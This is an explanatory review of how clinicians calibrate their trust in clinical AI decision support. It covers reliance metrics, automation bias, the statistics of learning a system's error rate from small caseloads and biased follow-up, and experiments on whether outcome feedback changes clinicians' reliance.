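# Calibrating clinician trust in AI through repeated interaction, trial periods and feedback

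## What is calibrated trust in a clinical AI system?

Clinical AI decision support is software that applies a statistical model to a patient's data and gives the clinician advice, such as a possible diagnosis, a risk score or a comment on a treatment plan. The clinician still makes the decision, so the benefit to the patient depends both on how often the advice is right and on whether the clinician follows it in the right cases. Knowing when to follow the advice is a skill that clinicians have to learn again for each new system. Clinicians who have learned it are usually said to have calibrated trust, which means that their trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability, across kinds of case as well as on average.

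Systems differ in what they show the clinician. An image reader, for example, marks where it has detected a possible hip fracture on an X-ray. The doctor considers both the X-ray and the mark when deciding whether to report a fracture. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, cites work in which this kind of help improved trainee doctors' detection of hip fractures.

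A deterioration alert runs in the background of the electronic health record. It computes a patient's risk from the recorded data and shows a warning only when the risk crosses a threshold. A nurse or doctor who sees a warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, decides whether to go to the bedside, start the sepsis protocol or dismiss the message. When no warning appears, they may not make any decision, but they are still using the system.

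A language model that comments on a consultation takes the clinician's typed notes and returns written remarks about, for example, a missing test, a dose that looks high for a child, or a diagnosis worth considering. The clinician decides which remarks, if any, should change the plan.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the clinician's belief about how far she can depend on the system's advice. Reliance is what she does with the advice: follow it, check it or reject it. Much of the theory connecting the two comes from research on autopilots and industrial plant. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this research, and clinical AI researchers still treat the review as foundational. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. It also describes two ways reliance can go wrong,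 misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is relying on automation too little, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The medical literature mostly calls these failures over-reliance and under-reliance.

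In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intention, and intention leads to action. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation also influence this process, and lack of time can still block the action afterward. So a doctor may trust a sepsis alert but leave it unanswered because she is resuscitating someone else. She may also follow an alert she distrusts because hospital protocol requires it.

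Reliance also affects trust. Operators who distrust a machine tend not to use it, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has little chance to grow. A small difference in initial trust can lead one operator to use fully automatic control and another to use fully manual control. Past faults also continue to affect trust. In experiments with a simulated plant, a simple equation in which a fault affects trust most at first and less over time accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

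This loop is probably weaker for clinical advice than for a pump controller. Lee and See point out that an operator who runs the pump by hand cannot observe how the automatic controller would have run it, whereas people can observe a system that only supplies information even when they don't rely on it. A radiologist sees the system's mark on the film whether or not she agrees with it. But seeing the mark is not enough for her to know whether it was right, and this lack of feedback matters more than the inertia.

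Lee and See separate three properties of appropriate trust. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function, situation or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Suppose a fracture detector is right on 96 of every 100 adult films and 64 of every 100 children's films. If the department sees equal numbers of each, the detector is right 80% of the time. A doctor who gives every film 80% trust matches that average but trusts the detector too little for adults and too much for children. Calibrated trust in the wider sense requires all three properties.

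### Initial trust and learned trust

Clinicians have some level of trust in an AI system before they first use it. Lee and See trace this trust to past experience in similar situations, including other people's experience passed on as reputation or gossip. A written statement of the automation's purpose can be enough to produce high trust before anyone has watched it perform. But people who expect a perfect machine may abandon it once they see it make mistakes.

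Choudhury and Elkefi (2022), in *Acceptance, initial trust formation, and human biases in artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to medicine. They argue that studies of trust have concentrated on accuracy, transparency and usability, which a clinician can discover only by using the system, and have neglected what makes her willing to use it the first time. In their model, she weights each piece of information on the screen by how urgent the decision is and how severe the patient's condition is. She acts on the information if the total passes a threshold that depends on her experience, expertise, workload and awareness of the situation. This is an opinion article and the formula is untested. It also assumes that a clinician has initial trust when she freely acts on the advice, which merges the belief with the behaviour that Lee and See carefully separated.

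Learned trust is the increase or decrease from this starting point that comes from using the system. Some clinicians intend to withhold most of their trust until they have used it. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a senior cardiologist said the system would first have to be shown to be safe on his own hospital's patients. Experiments that track trust over successive cases test whether people do revise it with experience.

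### The calibration of a model's probabilities

In statistics, calibration is a property of the model alone. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 in 100 develop sepsis. *When is AI “just another innovation”?* (Nilsen, Hald and Neher, 2026) lists calibrated trust and model calibration as separate matters for a hospital to manage.

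A model can be well calibrated without clinicians' trust in it being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Clinicians on a ward may ignore a model's excellent probabilities. Another model may double every risk, and an experienced nurse may have learned to halve its figures, which makes her trust better calibrated than the model. If the model were then recalibrated, meaning its probabilities were adjusted to fit observed frequencies, she would be halving numbers that are now correct. Good probabilities still help, because clinicians can use them to identify which pieces of advice are shaky, which they can't do with an average accuracy.

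### Two error rates

A clinician's reliance on AI advice can be scored once the correct answers are known. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is a share of the incorrect advice, and the under-reliance rate is a share of the correct advice. Neither can be worked out from the overall agreement rate alone.

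Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Her under-reliance is 5% (4 of 80) and her over-reliance is 50% (10 of 20). She accepts half of the system's errors even though following it in 86 of 100 cases looks sensible for a tool that is 80% accurate.

The table compares her with four other hypothetical clinicians using the same system. The last column assumes a yes-or-no decision, in which rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one.

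| Clinician | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Share of advice followed | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described above | 76 | 10 | 86% | 5% | 50% | 86 |
| Tells right from wrong every time | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Follows four in five, at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68 |
| Rejects only good advice | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 100% | 60 |
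| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80 |

Three of these clinicians follow exactly 80% of the advice, although one of them is perfect and another could hardly do worse. The number of cases followed equals 80, minus the right answers rejected, plus the wrong answers accepted, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out whenever they are equal in number. A clinician can therefore follow advice at a rate that matches the AI's accuracy without being calibrated.

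The last row shows why the over-reliance rate can mislead when read alone. In this example, a clinician who cannot tell the system's good answers from its bad ones does best by following all of them. She makes 80 correct decisions with an over-reliance rate of 100%, while the clinician who follows four in five at random has a lower over-reliance rate but makes 68 correct decisions. Judging a clinician requires both rates and preferably also her accuracy without the system.

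It is unclear whether over-reliance or under-reliance on AI is more common in medicine. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that novices tend to over-rely because they are worse at detecting errors, and that experts may under-rely. It also cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which rejecting good advice was the more frequent and more serious mistake.

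### Automation bias

Over-reliance is measured by outcomes, and one cause of it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A doctor who studies the film carefully but makes the same mistake as the software adds to the over-reliance rate without showing automation bias. Experimenters can partly separate these cases by asking for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequence like this. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so their results may not apply to consultants.

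Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, restrict automation bias to advice shown on the screen and propose a separate term, AI omission trust, for treating the absence of a flag as reassurance. Their example is a chest X-ray reader that detects 95% of lung nodules. A department can require radiologists to record their own opinion before they see a flagged region, but that rule does not apply when the software flags nothing. A patient whose nodule is among the missed 5% may therefore get a shorter look, and the record then shows an ordinary human error. This is an untested thought experiment, though Lee and See had already distinguished responding to a warning from depending on its absence. An evaluation of a deterioration alert should count patients who deteriorated without an alert among the wrong answers, because counting only the alerts that fired will understate over-reliance.

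### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Most researchers measure trust by asking about it. Of the 140 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues, 57 measured trust explicitly. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour such as overrides or changed decisions, and only six used a calibration measure, such as one comparing trust with a correct answer (a study could use several methods). Twenty-eight of the 57 reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system, but such a rise does not by itself show that users had become better at telling good advice from bad.

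Clinicians' answers to questions about trust can differ from their behaviour for ordinary reasons. A questionnaire records a general impression, but clinicians decide case by case whether to rely on a system, and one who rates it highly may still reject its advice about a patient whose history she knows well. Workload and hospital rules can affect behaviour without necessarily changing belief. A clinician may also agree with the system without trusting it, because she would have reached the same answer alone. People can also misjudge their own habits. Lee and See cite a study in which participants' self-reports suggested they preferred automated aids to human ones, although they were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Strong and colleagues conclude that the studies so far cannot establish the size of the gap between clinicians' reported trust and their behaviour, or even its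 usual direction.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that reliance measures, which might seem a better choice than questionnaires, miss much of what clinicians do with advice. In the usual experiment, the clinician accepts or rejects an output that answers the same question she has to answer. On a ward, she may take only part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. She may see the advice at a different point in her work, perhaps after she has placed the order. Her goal is broader than the model's task, so a wrong diagnosis that counts as misleading her in an experiment might in practice prompt a further test that finds the real problem. She may also use the system in ways its designers never planned, such as to explain a decision to a colleague or a patient.

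This position paper presents no new data and supports keeping reliance measures but using them in more realistic experiments. Its objection applies most strongly to a language model that comments on a consultation, where two of four remarks may be good and "followed" has no clear meaning. It is weaker for an image reader that gives a single finding, which a later scan can confirm. Partial reliance can sometimes be measured too. Some experimenters use the weight of advice, which is how far the clinician moves from her first estimate towards the system's, as a fraction of the distance between them. If she puts a risk at 10%, sees the system's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, the weight is one half. But she can also move halfway towards a wrong answer, so treating advice as one piece of evidence does not by itself protect her from error, and someone still has to find out whether the advice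 was right.

### Feedback to the clinician and feedback to the model

Outcome feedback is information the clinician receives about whether the advice on a case was right. For example, if the software marks a hip fracture, the doctor dismisses the mark, and a follow-up scan shows that the hip was broken, the doctor has a reason to trust the next mark a little more, even though the software has not changed.

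Clinician feedback goes the other way, from the clinician to the developers or the model. It consists of ratings, corrections, and overrides, which are recorded decisions to go against an alert or recommendation. The same doctor might have clicked "disagree" when she dismissed the mark. She would learn nothing from that click, and it would mislead the developers, because it would record only her disagreement, and the scan later showed that the software was right. A locked model stays the same until its maker issues a new version, even if the feedback is accurate.

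A hospital can have either flow without the other. Staff may send in ratings for a year and never hear how their patients fared. In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients, but its output is hidden from the clinicians caring for them. Developers can compare the output with what happened to each patient, but the clinicians get no information they could use to adjust their trust. If the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule, there is no override, and there is no outcome feedback unless someone later traces the cancer back to that image.

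## How much can a clinician learn about an AI system from their own cases?

A clinician who works with an AI system is using her own cases as a sample to estimate its error rate. How much she can learn depends on how many cases she sees and how often she finds out whether the advice was right. The statistics are simplest, and her situation is most favourable, if she learns the truth about every case soon afterwards.

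### A run of cases without an error

Even if a system has been right for all 100 of a clinician's patients, its error rate could still be 3%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n after n cases without an error.

If the system errs at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so this value is close to 3/n, which is the rule. For example, a system that errs in 3% of cases would make no mistakes in 100 cases about one time in twenty.

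Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations, but only for runs of more than 30 cases. A clinician needs 300 error-free cases to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1%, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that someone has checked each answer. A clinician can learn almost nothing about how the system performs on children's X-rays from a hundred adult ones, and if nobody checked its answers, it may have made errors that went unnoticed.

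### Starting from a prior belief

The Beta-binomial update gives a best estimate of the system's accuracy and works with any number of errors, while the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the error rate and applies only until the first error. The update describes the clinician's belief about the system's accuracy with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like counts of right and wrong answers. Each new answer adds one to the matching count, and the expected accuracy is the count of right answers divided by the total.

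A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one right answer and one wrong one to the count. After s right answers in n cases, the expected accuracy is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2). Ten right out of ten gives 11/12, or 92%, and 100 out of 100 gives 101/102, or 99%.

The uniform prior treats accuracies below 50% as just as likely as those above it, which is implausible for most products that reach a hospital, so it is less neutral than it looks. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters when the error count is zero. In their example, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. From those 167 patients, the rule of three gives an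 upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, while a prior centred on the old agent's rate gives 0.11%.

A clinician's initial trust in an AI system acts as the prior. Suppose the maker reports 90% accuracy and the system then gets 7 of her first 10 cases right. If she starts from the uniform prior, her estimate is 67%. If she gives the maker's figure the weight of 20 cases, it is 83%, and with the weight of 200 cases, it is 89%. All three estimates are correct updates. Whether the maker's figure deserves the weight of 200 cases depends on how closely the patients in the maker's study resemble hers, and she can't tell that from ten cases.

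Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the cautious upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Using a prior based on expert advice gave about 5%. Assuming a false-positive rate of zero, because there had been no false positives so far, would have made the disorder certain. A clinician has the same problem when a system that has never raised a false alarm gives its first alert.

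### A year of mammograms

A radiologist who reads thousands of screening mammograms a year still sees only a small sample of cancers. *Breast screening*, the English guidance for image readers, requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 screening cases. In a population where 6 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms in a year sees about 30 cancers.

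If a clinician sees 30 cancers in a year and her AI system marks 27 of them, its observed sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, is 90%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 74% to 97%, so she can't tell from that year's cases whether the system misses one cancer in four or one in thirty.

The interval widens when she looks at only one kind of patient or lesion. The table divides the same 30 hypothetical cancers by breast density, because dense tissue can hide a tumour. It also shows separately the cancers that appear as architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of shape without a clear lump.

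| Cancers in one year | Number | Found by the system | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 27 | 90% | 74–97% |
| In less dense breasts | 15 | 14 | 93% | 70–99% |
| In dense breasts | 15 | 13 | 87% | 62–96% |
| In dense breasts, seen as distortion | 5 | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |

She would need about 140 cancers to estimate the system's overall sensitivity to within five percentage points, which would take nearly five years. The maker may well have replaced the model by then. Many radiologists read far fewer mammograms than she does. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) gives minimum caseloads from 480 a year in the United States to 5,000 in Europe. A radiologist who reads 480 mammograms a year would see about three cancers in that time, and if the system found all three, the interval would still run from 44% to 100%.

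False alarms are much easier to learn about than missed cancers. The radiologist with 5,000 films sees 4,970 without cancer, and if the system wrongly marks a tenth of these, the interval for its false-alarm rate is only 9.2% to 10.9%. Within months she can judge well how often the system raises false alarms, while still knowing little about how often it misses a cancer. Her general impression of the system will probably depend more on the false alarms.

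The same difficulty arises in assessing radiologists themselves, and *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* attributes it to low disease incidence and small caseloads. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 films, about 30 of them from women with cancer. Their sensitivities ranged from 63% to 97%. If every reader had had the same 84% chance of detecting each cancer, luck alone would have produced sensitivities from roughly 70% to 97%.

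### Outcomes that arrive late, go elsewhere or never appear

These intervals assume that the radiologist finds out which of the 5,000 women had cancer, but often she finds out late or not at all. A cancer that both she and the system missed may come to light only when it appears between two screening rounds, as an interval cancer. Biopsy results go first to the pathologist and the surgeon. To counter this, the English screening programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* tells radiologists to have access to pathology or surgical follow-up data and to take part in audits and reviews of interval cancers. An emergency doctor may have no similar arrangement, and may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. When a nurse responds to a deterioration alert and the patient stays well, nobody can tell from that one case whether the alert was false or the treatment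 worked.

A harder problem is that outcomes are often known only for patients whom someone chose to biopsy or treat. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and epidemiologists call a closely related distortion in studies of diagnostic tests verification bias. It affects what the clinician believes about the system in two ways, which a different set of 30 hypothetical cancers can show. Here the radiologist orders a biopsy only when she is suspicious herself:

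- She and the system both spot 19 cancers.
- She alone spots 4.
- The system alone spots 2.
- Neither spots the other 5.

Suppose a clinician's cases include 30 cancers. She spots 23 of them, and biopsies confirm those 23. The AI system marked 19 of the 23, so its sensitivity appears to be 83%. Its true sensitivity is 70% (21 of 30), because it marked only two of the seven cancers she missed, and her calculation leaves those seven out.

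She dismissed the system's marks on the two cancers that only it spotted and ordered no biopsy, so she will remember those marks as false alarms. At least until those cancers surface, she will know of four cases in which she caught the system's mistakes and none in which it caught hers. She ends up thinking that the system finds more cancers than it does and that it adds nothing to her own reading.

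A larger sample does not remove the bias. *Breast cancer mammographic diagnosis performance in a public health institution* describes an audit of 9,668 mammograms at a Brazilian hospital. The auditors followed up the positive results for a year and counted films in the three lowest suspicion categories as negative. This method counts a cancer missed on a "negative" film as a correct answer.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

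Even without knowing outcomes, a clinician can notice how often the system agrees with her own opinion. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people use this agreement to judge a model. They recruited 301 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one participant would want to see the other again. On each of 30 tasks, the person made a prediction, saw the model's and then gave a final answer. Nobody learned whether any prediction was right.

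Lu and Yin randomly assigned each participant to one of three models. The first 20 tasks were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, although most of them had been wrong on six. All three models were right on 14 of these tasks, but one matched the majority's answers on 8, another on 14 and the third on all 20. The models gave identical predictions on the last ten tasks, which people felt unsure about. Any systematic difference in how much participants relied on the models in these ten tasks therefore came from how often their model had agreed with them earlier.

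People who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than people who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. People relied on the model more when it had agreed with them more often earlier, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated the model that agreed most as more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models were equally accurate.

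The way Lu and Yin built the models makes this result more worrying. The model that always agreed with the majority repeated all six of the majority's confident mistakes. The model that agreed least was right on all six of those tasks, and made its own six mistakes on tasks that most people got right. People relied on this model least, even though it could have corrected the most errors.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 tasks how accurate the model had been, either 50% or 80%. Participants then relied on the model more when the stated accuracy was higher, and their earlier agreement with the model, which had served as a proxy for accuracy, no longer had a clear effect.

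Their third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Among participants who felt sure on the cases where they agreed with the model, disagreeing with it on other cases they felt sure about made them rely on it less. Confident disagreement had no detectable effect on participants who had felt unsure when they agreed. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. This result is less certain than the others because agreement rates differed between the groups, and the analysis excluded about a quarter of the participants to correct for this.

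*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found a much weaker effect. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and the researchers arranged for the model to match each person's answer on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Agreement barely changed how much people relied on the model afterwards. It made people more confident in their own predictions, but only when they received no outcome feedback.

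The two studies may be compatible. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the model was well calibrated and showed its probability for each case, so participants could judge it by more than whether it agreed with them, much as they could in Lu and Yin's second experiment. Fogliato and colleagues also varied agreement on hard cases, where agreement is weak evidence that either the person or the model is right. Neither study tested clinicians, and a radiologist has better reasons to trust her confident judgements than someone predicting the outcome of strangers' dates.

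### Shared blind spots

A clinician can reasonably judge an AI system by how often it agrees with her if she is good at the task and her errors are independent of the system's. If she is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and the system is right in 90%, they should agree in 86%, because both are right in 85.5% and both are wrong in 0.5%. She can therefore infer the system's accuracy from her own accuracy and the agreement rate, without seeing any outcomes.

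A clinician cannot safely infer that an AI system is right because it agrees with them if both tend to be wrong on the same cases, which is likely in medicine. A faint tumour on a poor-quality image is hard for both to detect. A model trained on labels from radiologists' reports may also have learned to miss what radiologists miss.

A clinician who judges AI systems by how often they agree with her can choose the less accurate one. For example, she might be wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases and have two systems to choose from. The first is wrong on 10 other cases, so it is 90% accurate and agrees with her 80 times. The second is wrong on the same 10 cases as she is and on 5 more, so it is 85% accurate but agrees with her 95 times. Only the first system contradicts her on the 10 cases she gets wrong.

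A clinician's agreement with the system is even weaker evidence that it is reliable if she looks at its answer before making up her own mind. Some of the agreement then comes from her following its advice, so the system will seem more reliable the more she follows it.

### What a pooled audit adds

A hospital or screening programme can combine the cases of many clinicians and trace outcomes that no single clinician sees. Together, ten radiologists with the workload described above see about 300 cancers a year. If the system again finds 90% of them, the 95% interval narrows from 74–97% to 86–93%. If it finds 40 of 50 distortions in dense breasts, the interval is 67–89%, compared with 38–96% for one reader. This is just narrow enough to suggest that the system finds a smaller share of these cancers than of the rest.

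Pooling cases from many clinicians works better for assessing a locked model than for assessing people. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* combined 106,093 screening examinations and put the sensitivity of a single radiologist's reading at 63.9%, with an interval of 60.5% to 67.3%. Individual radiologists ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, so the average is inaccurate for some of them. A locked model is the same software for every clinician, so a colleague's cases are evidence about the model the clinician uses. Scanners and patients still differ between hospitals, which is a reason to report results for each site as well.

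*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital can use a silent trial to measure how well an AI system performs in particular subgroups of patients. Once clinicians see the outputs, the hospital can also log their edits, overrides and response times. These logs are harder to interpret, because a high rate of agreement may reflect either appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

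An organisation can make the same mistake as an individual clinician by judging an AI's accuracy against human opinion. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI models that extracted hospital quality measures from records. In nearly half of the cases where the AI and the human reviewers disagreed, the human was wrong. An audit that assumed the reviewers were correct would have counted all of those errors against the AI, so someone has to adjudicate the disagreements. Someone also has to check cases where the human and the AI agree, because both can make the same mistake.

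Pooling cases across hospitals does not by itself correct for selective follow-up. If a hundred hospitals followed up only their positive mammograms, their combined estimate would be very precise but wrong. Checking a random sample of unflagged films would require a very large sample. If the system and the reader together miss one cancer per 1,000 women, 500 films would contain half a missed cancer on average. For a disease this rare, it is more practical to link every screened woman's record to a cancer registry and wait for interval cancers to appear.

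Even a complete audit of the system doesn't show how its errors overlap with a particular clinician's. A radiologist can learn from pooled figures that the system is weak on distortions in dense breasts, but not whether she is weak there too. To find that out, she needs an audit that includes her own reading of each film, recorded before she sees the system's mark.

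## Do clinicians adjust their trust when they are shown the outcomes?

In an experiment, researchers can tell clinicians the correct answer for every case soon after they decide, which rarely happens in routine work. Experiments should therefore be the easiest place for clinicians to learn when to rely on an AI system, if they can learn this from experience. The experiments so far are few and mostly small. In some, clinicians' trust or behaviour shifted in the direction the evidence supported, but none clearly showed that outcome feedback made clinicians better at telling a system's right advice from its wrong advice.

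### Feedback after every case

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short written cases to each of 68 health professionals (59 registered nurses and 9 physicians). Each case described a fictional adult with a common complaint, followed by an AI system's diagnosis and recommendation. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and answered three questions about how much they trusted it. The researchers averaged these answers into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants then learned whether the advice was right. They gained 10 points for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 points otherwise.

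Ten of the 21 recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. The two series of cases, with 34 participants in each, both opened with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones.

An ideal learner who knew no medicine could have tracked the system's accuracy from this feedback. If she started from a uniform prior and updated it with the Beta-binomial rule, she would have expected the system to be right 83% of the time after the first four cases, 63% after the next two and 48% at the end. By then she would have had no reason to accept a recommendation just because it came from the system.

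The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). Overall, they accepted about two-thirds of the recommendations, although fewer than half were right. Their clinical knowledge helped them make the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation.

Trust was about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale when the advice was wrong. Participants gave these ratings before they received feedback on the case, so they must have noticed something implausible in the advice itself. The same explanation applies to the biggest visible drop in trust. In one series, mean trust fell from 5.4 at the fourth case to 3.6 at the fifth, where the first wrong recommendation appeared. Participants did not yet know it was wrong, and all the feedback up to then had been good. Despite this drop, 16 of the 34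 participants in that series accepted the recommendation.

Over the whole experiment, trust fell by 0.027 points per case, or about half a point from the first case to the last. The entire decline came from one series, in which trust fell by about 1.1 points. Trust stayed flat in the other series, although those participants also saw 11 errors. The cause of the difference is unknown because the two series used different cases and only the second had a time limit.

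A fall in average trust is part of what an ideal learner would show, but learning to recognise wrong advice would be more useful, and participants showed little sign of it. The gap in their trust between right and wrong recommendations did not detectably widen with experience. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, when they had seen only good advice. They accepted 51% of the ten wrong recommendations that came later. This comparison is rough because some of the later cases may have been harder, but it does not suggest that feedback made participants more careful.

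In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust was wider among participants with more than ten years' experience and narrower on cases that participants found difficult. This may be because they spotted errors using their medical knowledge rather than what they had learned about the system, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

The experiment has serious limits. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences. ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and a single physician reviewed them. Most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all of these diagnoses alone. In the timed series, the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers changes the rates only slightly, with participants accepting 52% of the wrong advice and rejecting 13% of the right advice.

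The most important limit is that the system was wrong more often than right. No hospital would knowingly keep such a product, and its users need only learn to stop using it. Clinicians using a system that is 90% accurate have to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong, and 21 cases would give them about two errors to learn from.

### Working out the error from patients' recoveries

In a clinic, nobody tells clinicians when the AI system was wrong. They see whether each patient recovers, and have to compare many patients to find out whether the advice made sense. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments to test whether physicians can do this. They recruited 241 physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

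Each physician imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious drug that was still in development. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. The physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label, chose whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

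| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, both groups | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug, both groups | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating, both groups | 50 | 0 |

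In both experiments, the physicians as a group failed to notice that the labels meant nothing. They treated far more of the patients the system labelled highly sensitive, and rated the drug as nearly 20 points more effective in those patients. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug did not work.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look right. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. Because the drug worked, she would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, a difference due entirely to her prescribing. To notice this, she had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were the same in both groups.

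After this, the physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI system's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues did not ask for this rating in the second experiment. Neither the rating nor a physician's general attitude towards AI had a detectable relation to how many patients she treated or how closely she followed the labels. A hospital would therefore have learned little about how these physicians used the system by asking whether they found it reliable.

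With 27 and 17 treated patients, the two observed recovery rates would often differ by 14 percentage points or more by chance, so a physician who believed the labels at the start could reasonably have kept part of that belief. Vinas and colleagues also point out that their participants knew nothing about the disease, and that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told the participants whether the system was validated or experimental.

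Some physicians may also have misunderstood the rating scale and reported the recovery rate among treated patients, without subtracting recoveries that would have happened anyway. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, which was the recovery rate among treated patients. This could explain part of the overestimate in the second experiment, but not why physicians rated the two groups differently. Evidence against the drug was also readily available, since the average physician in the second experiment left about 25 patients untreated and about 18 of them recovered.

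### Specialists who saw their own results

The most favourable evidence comes from a small experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), in which 12 dermatologists at German university hospitals sorted images of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. Each classified 100 images alone, then the same 100 with a neural network's answer and stated confidence. The network was right 82% of the time. The dermatologists were right 65% of the time alone and 74% with its help.

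They did the assisted round in two halves of 50 images and received their results after the first half. The share of disagreements in which they switched to the network's answer rose from 38% before they saw the results to 49% afterwards. When their own first answer was wrong, it rose from 39% to 52%. Switching more often was appropriate because the network was right in roughly seven out of ten disagreements.

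This could easily be chance. Each dermatologist had only about 18 disagreements in each half, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the changes in sensitivity and specificity were not statistically significant. No comparison group continued without seeing results, so the dermatologists might also have improved just from practice with the network. Practice at reading the images is a less likely explanation, because they did not improve between the two halves of the unassisted round.

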